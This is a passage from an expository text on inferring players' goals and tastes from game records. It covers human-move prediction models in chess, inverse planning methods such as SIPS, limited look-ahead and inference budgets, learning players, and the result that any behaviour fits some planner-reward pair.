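The probabilities in the sacrifice example were invented. An analyst of real games needs to estimate them, and one way is to look at what other players do in similar positions.

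*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the move a person at a given level would make in a chess position. Chess players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band on Lichess, a free chess website.

Maia predicted the human player's move correctly up to 53% of the time. Stockfish, then the world's top chess program, chose the same move as the human in 33 to 41% of positions, depending on how far ahead the researchers let it search. Leela, a program that taught itself by playing against itself, matched the human's move at most 46% of the time. Searching less deeply makes Stockfish play worse, but it doesn't make its mistakes resemble a weak player's. Even for weak players, the strongest versions of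 Stockfish usually predicted moves better than the weaker versions did. Each Maia network did best on players close to the level it had learned from.

All the programs predicted moves more accurately when one was clearly better than the rest. This fits the earlier point about forced moves, since players with different tastes tend to agree in such positions.

Several successors have improved on Maia. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared them on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, leaving out the first ten moves of each game:

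| Model | Year | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2025 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

No model could predict players' moves with close to 100% accuracy because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. For weighing evidence, the probability a model gives the move played matters more than whether its first guess was right. Maia-2's typical probability for that move was about one in four.

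The preceding moves and the clock are also circumstances to correct for. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained a model on somewhat slower games. Adding the last 20 moves to the current position raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the time control and the time left on the clock raised it by another 2.38, to 55.23%. A wild sacrifice with ten seconds left is weaker evidence of a taste for sacrifices than the same move with ten minutes left.

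With a baseline like this, an analyst can define a player's style as the departure from what others of equal strength would do:

departure = log [P(move | position, this player) / P(move | position, players of equal strength)]

This has the same form as the weight of a move, with two groups of players instead of two goals. *Matilda* (2026) builds the idea into a chess model that starts from Maia-3's prediction for players of a given rating and treats style as the adjustment that prediction needs for a particular player.

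Individual players differ from the average, but fairly little. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapted Maia to individual players, which improved its accuracy at predicting their moves by a little over 4 percentage points on average. The adapted models could then identify a player from a pool of 400 with 98% accuracy, using only that player's moves in 100 games. Small differences from the average can therefore be enough to identify a player when they recur over thousands of moves.

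That method needed at least 5,000 games from each player. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needed only 20 because they started from a model of a similar player with many recorded games. This raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) covers 47,864 chess players in one model, which predicted 59.0% of moves, compared with 54.4% for its general version. The same approach raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1% in Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football.

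A departure from the baseline doesn't necessarily reflect a preference. McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify players from their mistakes alone, and a player who keeps overlooking the same kind of threat presumably doesn't enjoy doing so. A baseline can also hide a preference that everyone shares. If most club players enjoy attacking the king so much that they do it more often than is good for their results, a model of club players will predict those attacks, so they won't show up as departures.

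### When players choose their own positions

Correcting for position treats the position as outside the player's control. That was true of the starting distances in the combat simulation, which the researchers set. In most games, though, players help create the positions they face and can steer towards the ones they like.

Suppose a player loves sacrifices and so opens with a gambit, a line that gives up a pawn early for a quick attack. The attack often leads to positions where a piece sacrifice is sound. Other players of equal strength would sacrifice there 90% of the time, and this player does so 95% of the time. Comparing players in the same position therefore shows only a slight difference, because the preference had its main effect earlier, when the player chose the opening.

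Suppose also that a player who loves sacrifices chooses the gambit with probability 0.6, and a player who only wants to win chooses it with probability 0.2. Choosing the gambit once then triples the odds that the player loves sacrifices, while ten sound sacrifices together multiply those odds by only 1.7. An analyst who starts reading at move 15 misses the gambit and has only the weaker evidence from the sacrifices.

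Most of the chess studies leave out the opening. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drop the first five moves by each side, and Monroe and colleagues drop the first ten, because players may have memorized them. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) describes the opening as the most identifiable part of a game, yet its main test of identifying players begins at move 15. Leaving out the opening makes sense for studying decisions in unfamiliar positions, but it may discard the best evidence of what a player likes.

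In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players, including Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games, and Hanna compared their openings with those of 1,609 real games between the eight players. With one of the two main modelling methods, matching each model to its own player gave the closest fit among all 40,320 ways of assigning the models to the players. The models had therefore learned individual opening habits that the players carried over to new opponents.

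A habit may still be instrumental. Grandmasters prepare certain openings because they score well, and amateurs often play what a teacher or a book recommended. An analyst who applies Bayes' rule as if every game were a fresh decision overstates the evidence from repetition. Ten choices of the gambit would then multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But a player who has learned only one opening has made one decision and repeated it, so the right figure may be closer to 3.

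Steering after the opening is harder to detect. A player who likes open, attacking positions may choose slightly sharper moves all game, each only 1.1 times as likely as it would be for someone indifferent to such positions. No single move stands out, but twenty of them together raise the odds that the player has this preference by a factor of 6.7. A baseline that includes the last 20 moves, as Otter's does, can hide some of this steering, because the player's earlier choices have already shaped its prediction of the next move. Similarly, some players get into time trouble because they like to think for a long time, and correcting for time pressure hides that preference.

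An analyst can avoid part of the problem by keeping the opening in the analysis and judging it like any other choice. A gambit that scores as well as the quieter openings a player knows resembles a sound sacrifice, since a player who only wants to win might also choose it. But if the player scores 40% with the gambit and 55% with a quiet opening against similar opponents, and keeps choosing the gambit for years, wanting to win is a poor explanation, unless the player has never noticed the difference.

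## Explaining detours by reconstructing the player's plan

Other players' moves show how unusual a choice was in its position, but not its purpose. Inverse planning tries to infer the purpose by reconstructing the player's plan. The analyst lists the goals the player might have had, works out how someone with each goal would plan from that position, and assigns more probability to the goals whose plans better predict the recorded moves. Like Bayesian IRL, inverse planning uses Bayes' rule. The two differ mainly in emphasis, since analysts using inverse planning usually compare a short list of goals and put more work into the planning model.

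The method is most useful when a player seems to be going the wrong way. Suppose the dungeon is a single corridor. A yellow gem lies in the open, two squares to the player's right. A red gem is four squares to the right, behind a locked door, and the key is three squares to the left. The player takes one step left, away from both gems. If each step costs 1 and α is 1, the planning model gives:

| Goal | Shortest route if the player starts left | Shortest route if the player starts right | Probability of a step left |
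|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem | 10 steps | 12 steps | 0.88 |
| Yellow gem | 4 steps | 2 steps | 0.12 |

The step left multiplies the odds in favour of the red gem by 7.4. A reader who began with even odds should now be 88% confident that the player wants the red gem, and 99.8% confident once the player reaches the key. If the planning model did not include the door, a step left would have a probability of 0.12 under both goals, so it would not change the odds.

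Fetching the key is a subgoal, something the player does only on the way to a final goal.

### Changes of mind and errands on the way

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people interpret movement in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, called an alien, move through mazes of 17 by 9 squares with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused at various points so that they could rate how likely each goal was.

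In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, participants thought B was less likely to be its goal than when it went round a solid wall. A dot heading for B could have taken a shorter route through the gap.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the single-goal model, the dot has one goal throughout and any detour is random error. In the changing-goal model, the dot has a fixed probability of switching goals after each move. In the subgoal model, it may go through one particular square on its way to the goal. Under the last-move rule, the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, regardless of the rest of the path. The researchers asked different questions in two further experiments, and the table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers.

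| Task | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal during the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge the goal at an earlier point, after seeing the rest | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did well on the first task because most paths had only one sensible interpretation. It failed when the latest steps fit A and B equally well. If the dot had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but under the rule they were about equally likely.

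In the second task, the single-goal and subgoal models had to produce the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers varied. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to see changes of goal.

The third task comes closest to studying a player over several games. Twenty-three participants saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and then judged which of two routes it would take from a different starting point. If the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through one square, participants expected it to do so again. The single-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of mind, so it predicted more such changes at random.

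### How much of a detour shows a subgoal

An analyst can explain any path perfectly by adding enough subgoals. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who strays slightly from the direct route home. The person may have stopped at the market one day and the post office another, or may just have wandered. Bayes' rule limits such explanations because each particular subgoal has a low prior probability.

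Suppose there is a 10% chance that a player has a subgoal, and that it is equally likely to be any of 100 squares. Each square then has a prior of 0.001, compared with 0.9 for no subgoal. Suppose also that, as in the corridor, each step out of the way is 7.4 times as likely if the player is heading for a particular square. A detour with two such steps raises the odds of that subgoal by a factor of 55, but they are still 16 to 1 against. If the player makes the same detour on a second trip, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour, and after a third trip they are about 180 to 1. A single detour with four steps out of the way is as much evidence as two trips with two steps each.

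Letting the goal change freely removes this constraint, because any step can then be explained as a move towards whatever the player wanted at that moment. Such an explanation can fit every detour afterwards but does little to predict what the player will do. Baker and colleagues compared the models by calculating the probability of all the paths in an experiment under each one. For the third experiment, the natural logarithm of that probability was −236.5 for the subgoal model, −294.3 for the changing-goal model and −391.5 when goals changed freely.

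Even in the first experiment, a model that let the goal change freely predicted the paths slightly worse than one with a single fixed goal, although it matched people's ratings much better. A model can therefore agree with observers and still be wrong about the player. The dots had no goals, so the experiments could show only how people interpret movement.

People don't always find efficient movement easier to interpret. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments in which people often recognized a goal faster from movements that were far from optimal than from optimal ones.

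### Simulating a player who plans a little at a time

In a noisily rational model, the player knows the best route from every square but occasionally slips. Real players also make bad plans and follow them carefully. Suppose the player in the corridor wants the red gem, forgets that the door is locked, and walks three steps right before turning back for the key. If each wrong step is a separate slip with probability 0.12, the chance of all three is about 0.0017. If one plan in ten overlooks the door, the chance is about 0.1, because a single mistake accounts for all three steps. A model that allows only slips can therefore reject the true goal because of one oversight.

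Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the mistakes into the planning. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of hypotheses about the player's goal and plan and updates them as it reads the record:

1. Create a set of hypotheses, each with a goal drawn from the prior. The main tests used ten hypotheses per goal.
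2. For each hypothesis, draw a search budget at random. This is the number of positions the player examines before acting, and it averaged 38 in the tests.
3. Search for a plan within that budget, using a randomized version of a standard search algorithm called A*. The chance of examining a position next is proportional to exp(−f/T). Here f is the cost of reaching the position plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and T sets how erratic the search is. When the budget runs out, the player adopts the path to the last position chosen, even if it stops well short of the goal.
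4. Make the next move in the plan and compare the result with the record. Multiply the hypothesis's weight by the probability of observing the recorded position if the hypothesis were right. If the plan led somewhere else, the hypothesis loses most of its weight.
5. Keep following the plan until it runs out or leads to a position it didn't allow for, then return to step 2.
6. Whenever a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop the light ones and copy the heavy ones.

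At any point in the record, the probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that include it. For records with serious mistakes, the researchers added another step that tries goals near the player's current position and revises plans from about where they went wrong.

SIPS saves computing time because it extends a plan only when the player reaches its end. Bayesian IRL must compute the value of positions across the whole game, for every goal, before it can interpret the first move.

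Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two on four problems. In Taxi, a driver carries a passenger across a grid. Doors, Keys & Gems resembles the corridor but has a larger maze and keys that work only once. In Block Words, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and in Intrusion Detection, an attacker targets computer servers. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first after three quarters of a record, and the average computing time per move.

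| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | SIPS, seconds per move | Bayesian IRL, seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

Bayesian IRL's 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, mainly because it hadn't finished calculating the values, even after 250,000 updates. The researchers also ran a version that was given all the test records in advance and calculated values only for positions that occurred in them. At the same stage, that version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on all four problems, with 80% in Doors, Keys & Gems and 100% in Intrusion Detection. It also took less time per move than SIPS on every problem except Doors, Keys & Gems. It could not be used on a game in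 progress, but an analyst with a finished record could do something similar, so SIPS's advantages in the table matter mainly while a game is still being played.

The comparison also favoured SIPS because the imperfect records came from simulated players that planned exactly as SIPS assumes. A small test used records from five people. Three quarters of the way through the records, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem records and 73% of the word records.

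### Turning back and getting stuck

The case for modelling plans is stronger when players make large mistakes. In one gem record, the player picks up a key and unlocks a door, apparently on the way to the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key, which is needed for the blue gem. SIPS switches its inference to blue when the player turns back. Bayesian IRL still rates yellow as more likely because it treats mistakes as random slips, and a player who slips at random could well undo a few steps by accident.

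Eight people judged ten such records, six of which included detours or failures. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with the version of Bayesian IRL that saw the records in advance.

Another player uses their only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem, without first collecting the two other keys needed to reach it. This puts the blue gem permanently out of reach. SIPS still identifies it as the goal, because its simulated players head for places that look close to a gem and may overlook what they will need later. Bayesian IRL infers that the goal is the red gem.

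An older method, plan recognition as planning, also fails here. It scores a goal by how much longer the player's route is than the shortest one, and it assumes that the player can still reach the goal. After the mistake, it gives all three gems the same probability, although it had already ruled out the red one. On records of perfect play, however, it identified the right gem every time, even a quarter of the way through. SIPS was right 73% of the time at that point, but the older method took up to 30 times as long as SIPS.

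Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended SIPS to three kinds of mistake. A player may temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, plan too short a distance ahead, or make a move by accident. The researchers designed 16 records for the gem game and 16 for Block Words, and compared the model's output with the judgements of 18 people for the gem game and 27 for Block Words.

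In one record, a player who wants the red gem uses up a key and can no longer reach the gem. People and the full model both identified the goal as soon as the player unlocked the first door. A noisily rational model shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could still get. In another record, the player spells "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People and the full model favoured "pear" from the moment the misspelling appeared. The noisily rational model favoured words such as "reap", which take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

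The full model's correlations with people's judgements were 0.87 and 0.86 in the two games, higher overall than those of any simpler version. In the gem game, though, models that allowed only for accidental moves did slightly better on records that contained only such moves. In Block Words, the noisily rational model also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the player had to undo only one or two moves. The full model's additions help most when one bad plan produces a long run of wrong moves.

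A player may also overlook part of the position. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the idea that people with limited attention plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, and tries to estimate their biases from their actions.

### Puzzles that people had solved themselves

Researchers designed or simulated most of the records in these studies. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) analysed data from 95 people who played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares. Each participant tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of them impossible, and then guessed which of two squares another player was aiming for.

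Participants made about 15 moves on average before giving up on the impossible puzzles. A simulated player that searches and replans made about 36. A perfect planner would see at once that there was no solution. An analyst who rules out unreachable goals will therefore misread real attempts to reach them. The participants didn't make this mistake as observers. When they saw someone move towards an impossible goal, their average confidence in the possible one fell from 0.56 to 0.24.

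The replanning model also predicted observers' guesses much better than a model of players who work out the best plan in advance. It did about as well as, or better than, a model built from the participants' own solutions.

Thinking time can be a clue to a player's goal when the record includes it. Before a key move, participants thought for an average of 7.75 seconds if they had the harder goal and 2.84 seconds if they had the easier one. As observers, they gave the easier goal a probability of 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one. Across all the puzzles, though, adding time to the replanning model didn't improve its match with people's guesses.

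### Goals nobody has listed

Most of these tests gave the observer between two and five possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gave no such list. In its version of Block Words, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which meant between 145 and 807 words. A hundred people watched the blocks move and typed their guesses, with 50 people for each of the 16 scenarios.

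The model guesses words by completing what the player has already spelled, then uses inverse planning to discard guesses that don't fit the moves. If the player has stacked "ink", for instance, "pink" is an obvious guess. If the player then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would need to move the T again.

In garden-path scenarios, the first moves seem to spell part of one word but are only a means of spelling another. People kept their early guesses for some time, and so did the model when limited to considering two words at once. Full Bayesian inference over every possible word was less easily misled.

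The researchers measured how far the model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-word model scored 0.35, full inference scored 0.31, and guessing without inverse planning scored at most 0.32. People's overlap with one another was 0.44. The differences are small, and the researchers excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because participants never revised their guesses or never removed any. The result is better evidence about how people cope with many possible goals than about how an analyst should handle them.

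Newer methods are also designed to widen the list of candidate goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) writes each candidate goal as a small computer program, which can include subgoals and their order. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes the candidates and inverse planning weighs them. One example starts with 20 guesses about a colleague's taste in food.

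Adding Bayesian reasoning to a language model doesn't always help. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulated a robot that had to infer a person's goal without a list of possible goals. Small language models ranked the right goal first 56.4% of the time. An earlier method that adds Bayesian reasoning did so 56.7% of the time and made slightly more mistakes while helping.

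*GRAIL* (2026) learns from examples how players with each goal behave, so it can predict habitual detours instead of counting them as errors. In a grid game with four goals and imperfect players, one version identified every goal from 30% of the moves. But it needs examples from players whose goals are known, which old game records rarely provide. None of these newer results comes from people playing a game, so the results from the five players in the SIPS test and the Sokoban participants are still more relevant.

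### When the list is incomplete or the record stops early

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if the player's true goal isn't one of them. Under the usual definition of the problem, which *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) also adopts, the list always includes the true goal. Suppose the player in the corridor is exploring and wants to see what is at the left end. An analyst who lists only the two gems will be 99.8% confident that the goal is the red gem by the time the player reaches the key.

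As a precaution, the analyst can add an "anything else" option that gives every legal move the same probability. On the way to the key, the red gem as the goal still fits the moves better than this option, by about 5 to 1. If the player then continues left for four more steps, the odds shift to 57 to 1 in favour of "anything else". The analyst then knows that something is missing from the list, but not what.

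If the record ends when the player reaches the key, the moves don't show whether the player wanted the gem or only the key. The answer then depends entirely on the prior, and people's priors may favour the wrong goal. Before seeing any moves, the Sokoban participants favoured the easier goal. Zhang and colleagues model this tendency by making each goal's prior inversely proportional to the length of its shortest solution plus 5. In the corridor, this gives 3 + 5 = 8 for the key and 10 + 5 = 15 for the red gem, so the key starts with a probability of 65%. An observer with that prior would take the key for the player's final goal. If key collectors wander at random after reaching the key, the player would have to take two steps back towards the door before the gem became the more likely goal.

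SIPS has no general solution to this, because it treats every goal on its list as final. In the dungeon, an experimenter could open the door and see whether the player still fetched the key. A chess player who resigns on move 25 may have spent ten moves preparing an attack they never launched, so the score sheet contains only the preparation.

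## Telling a mistake from a preference when players see only a few moves ahead

An analyst who reconstructs a player's plan has to decide how far ahead the player looked, and that decision can reverse the analyst's conclusion. Suppose White lets Black capture a knight, gives check on the next move, and wins Black's queen on the move after that. If a knight is worth three pawns and a queen nine, White is three pawns down after each of the first two moves and six up after the third. White's first move looks like a choice to lose a knight if the analyst assumes that White looked only one move ahead, as far as Black's reply, but like a choice to gain material if the analyst assumes a look-ahead of three moves.

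An observer can also mistake a blunder for a preference. Suppose a player takes a pawn and loses a rook to a trap two moves later, a net loss worth four pawns. An observer who assumes the player looked three moves ahead will think the player saw the trap and took the pawn anyway, which looks like greed. But a player who looked only one move ahead would have thought the pawn was free.

Suppose the only alternative in each position is a quiet move that changes nothing. The player is noisily rational, with values measured in pawns and α set to 1. A player who likes sacrificing or grabbing pawns adds four pawns to the value of that kind of move.

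| Move | Assumed look-ahead | Expected change in material | Probability if the player only wants to win | Probability if the player has the taste | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | 1 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.73 | 15 |
| Knight sacrifice | 3 | +6 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Pawn grab | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| Pawn grab | 3 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.50 | 28 |

An analyst who always assumes a short look-ahead will mistake good calculation for a taste for sacrifices. Always assuming a long look-ahead makes oversights look like greed. It is safer to treat the look-ahead as uncertain. If look-aheads of one move and three moves are equally likely, the pawn grab favours greed by only 2 to 1, and the knight sacrifice favours a taste for sacrifices by 1.7 to 1.

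Suppose the same player made both moves. Someone who found the knight sacrifice without a special liking for sacrifices was probably looking three moves ahead (about 95%), so an oversight is a less likely explanation for the pawn grab. If the player looks equally far ahead in both positions, the pawn grab now favours greed by about 10 to 1. One move can therefore change how we interpret another, because it is evidence of how far ahead the player looks.

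### Sham and real sacrifices

In *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess* (1935), the Austrian master Rudolf Spielmann divided sacrifices into sham and real ones. In a sham sacrifice, the player can calculate how it will regain the material or lead to mate. The knight in the example and Morphy's queen are both sham sacrifices. In a real sacrifice, the player gives up material for something less definite, such as an attack or a lead in development, and may have to play on for a long time with fewer pieces.

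This distinction is different from the one between sound and unsound sacrifices, because a real sacrifice can be sound even when the player couldn't have proved it at the board.

A longer look-ahead is enough to explain a sham sacrifice but not a real one. If the compensation is an attack that might succeed in fifteen moves, an observer who counts material three, five or seven moves ahead will find a loss every time and may infer that the player likes losing pieces. The observer also has to know how the player judges the position at the end of the search. A player who thinks an exposed enemy king is worth four pawns will give up a knight for it even with no special liking for sacrifices.

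A real sacrifice can still be evidence of taste, because the player accepts a risk. If a quieter move offered equally good chances, choosing the sacrifice makes it more likely that the player likes risk or attack. A sham sacrifice that wins a queen by force carries no such risk, so a liking for risk isn't needed to explain it.

### Inferring the search budget together with the goal

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much players search and what they want from the same moves. A player's inference budget is the amount of search the player does before moving, and it is latent because the record doesn't show it. Sequential Inverse Plan Search also gives its simulated players limited budgets, but its researchers chose in advance how large those budgets tend to be. In the latent inference budget model, the probability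 of a move is:

P(move | position) = Σ P(budget | player) × P(move | position, reward, budget)

The sum runs over all possible budgets. The first factor is how often this player searches that much, and the second is how likely someone with that reward and budget is to choose the move. The analyst looks for the rewards and budget distributions that together make the recorded moves most probable. In the basic model, the players share one reward function but can differ in their budgets.

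Many search methods make it practical to compute this for every budget because they work in steps. To look four moves ahead, a program first looks one, two and three moves ahead, and it could stop after any of these steps and choose a move. Jacob and colleagues use such methods, known as anytime algorithms, because one run with the largest budget also produces the results for all the smaller ones.

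The usual noise model can't be used to tell a mistake from a preference in this way. A noisily rational player's probability of choosing a move depends on how good the move is, but not on how hard its value is to work out. Suppose a player faces two kinds of position, and the best move gains the same amount of material in both. In the first, the gain is immediate, and the player takes it 95% of the time. In the second, it comes after a three-move combination that starts with a sacrifice, and the player finds it 20% of the time. A noise model with one α for the player must predict the same rate for both. If the analyst lets the rewards vary to improve the fit, the fitted rewards will include a dislike of sacrifices worth 4.3 pawns when α is 1.

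A limited budget for looking ahead explains the difference without any dislike of giving up pieces. Suppose the player chooses the winning move 95% of the time after looking far enough ahead and 5% of the time otherwise. If the player looks far enough in one position out of six, the overall rate is the observed 20%. The analyst can test the two explanations with sacrifices that pay off sooner. A player who sees only a few moves ahead will make them, but a player who dislikes giving up pieces will be more reluctant, however soon the reward comes.

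Jacob and colleagues tested the model on computer-generated mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The simulated players searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, then used a rule of thumb to estimate the value of the position they would reach. The table shows how often each method predicted a player's next step in positions the researchers had held back.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly |
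|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 0 | 5% |
| Fixed budget of 20 | 16% |
| Noise model | 20% |
| Latent inference budget | 44% |

The test favoured the new model, because the players searched exactly as it assumes. The competition was also weak, since a random guess among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. More interestingly, the model recovered the players' budgets for looking ahead almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining mistakes came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. Even with the right kind of planning model, then, the players' rewards were harder to infer than their budgets.

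For chess, they modelled players with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The budget was the number of positions added to the tree. They trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then estimated budgets from a second set of about 75,000 moves.

The network predicted 42.06% of moves without any search. Adding search, with budgets fitted to players of different ratings, raised accuracy to 44.17%. The rival method reached 43.77% by keeping the search at a fixed size and adjusting how strongly it favoured moves that people usually play, rather than by adding ordinary noise. Grouping the games by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed led to similarly small gains. The estimated budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available,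 as one would expect if they measure how much people think.

In these chess tests, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win. They fixed how positions were judged, then fitted only the budgets. The results therefore don't show whether the method could discover an unusual goal in a chess record. If someone avoids exchanging queens because they enjoy complicated positions, a model whose only goal is winning can account for those moves only by changing the budget, so the preference would appear as a limit on thinking.

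### How far people look ahead

Estimates of look-ahead from other games can help an analyst choose a reasonable planning model. One much-studied game is four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are easy to learn, but the game has too many positions for anyone to play well by memorizing them. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the game to study people with brain damage, gives the number of possible unfinished positions as about 1.2 × 10¹⁶.

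In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players of the game they studied plan further ahead. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that a model combining a search through possible moves with a way of scoring the resulting positions describes people's moves well, both in the laboratory and online.

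Beginners may hardly look ahead at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on studies of more than 1,000 people with 121 board games, nearly all new to them. Most of the games were variations on noughts and crosses with different boards, numbers of pieces required in a row, or rules for winning. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and judged how likely each side was to win.

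The researchers compared these judgements with simulated games between players who looked one step ahead. The simulated players preferred moves that advanced their own line or blocked the opponent's, with some randomness. Simulating about six games per person best matched how much people's judgements varied. This model explained 81% of the variance in the average judgements, close to the 82% that one half of the participants' answers could explain in the other half's. A version that looked about five steps ahead and judged positions more expertly explained 65%, and random play explained 47%.

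This experiment is only indirect evidence about game records, because judging who will win isn't the same as choosing a move. Collins and colleagues also had people play the games for the first time, and report that the one-step model generally captures their moves. An analyst should therefore expect people playing a game for the first time to fall into two-move traps regularly, whatever their goals are.

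How far players look ahead also changes from one position to the next. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. For each kind of puzzle, people's first attempts best matched a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. An analyst who measured these people's look-ahead on easy puzzles would have underestimated how far ahead they could plan on hard ones.

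The inference from the knight sacrifice to the pawn grab is weaker if a player's look-ahead varies between positions. A player may search three moves deep when there are checks and captures to consider, then take a loose pawn after a glance. If the analyst can't infer anything about look-ahead in the first position from look-ahead in the second, the evidence for greed falls from 10 to 1 back to 2 to 1. The latent inference budget model lets the budget vary between moves, but in its basic form the chances of a large or small budget depend on the player, not the position.

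Players also fail to consider some moves at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which compares game programs with the statistical models that economists use, discusses standard opening sequences in Go. Experts may not consider moves outside these sequences until someone shows that they work. Economists call the options a person considers the consideration set. A player who never thought of a move hasn't rejected it, so not playing it is no evidence of dislike. A model that searches ten moves ahead along every line can still be wrong about a player who looks just as far ahead but along only three lines.

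### Players who are still learning

All these models treat a player's skill as roughly fixed, but many records cover a period in which the player is improving. Suppose someone takes the poisoned pawn in most of their first ten games, loses a rook each time, and never does it again. Averaged over a hundred games, they seem to have a mild preference for taking pawns. The order of the games suggests instead that they never wanted the pawn enough to give up a rook for it, and needed some time to learn that taking it would lose one.

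In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer about the preferences of an agent that is still learning. The agent sees the reward from each choice, but the observer sees only the choices. Their results are very different for the two kinds of learner they consider.

A no-regret learner's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can work out such a learner's best option but can't reliably learn anything about the others. The proof uses a learner who makes the same choice every time, like a player who opens every game with the same gambit. The player may strongly prefer the gambit to every other opening, or may be indifferent between all of them. Either way the player has no regret, so an observer can't tell which is true, however long the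 record is.

Predicting the best option, however, is easy, because the observer can assume that the player wants whatever they chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these predictions is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own total loss.

The second kind of learner gradually becomes noisily rational, so it still sometimes chooses inferior options. The player's choice frequencies show how much the player likes each option. If a player's openings settle at 60% for the gambit, 30% for a quiet opening and 10% for a third, and α is 1, the gambit is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than the quiet opening, which is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than the third. The observer has to know α, because both gaps would be half as large if it were 2. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows, provided the player learns fast enough.

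These guarantees have limited use for chess. When the situation changes from move to move, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the value of each move but not its reward, so an observer still can't tell ends from means. They also acknowledge that people with limited look-ahead don't fit the second model, which assumes that a noisily rational player knows the true values.

### Planner-reward pairs that fit any play

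Limited search, overlooked moves and learning can each explain a move without changing the player's goal. If the analyst can choose the explanation freely, any goal will fit the recorded moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and show why more observations don't help.

A player can be modeled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, written p(R). The planner contains all the player's skill, habits and blind spots. A planner-reward pair fits a player with policy π if p(R) = π. A theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

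The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner produces π whether the player wants to win, lose, or arrange the pawns in a pattern.

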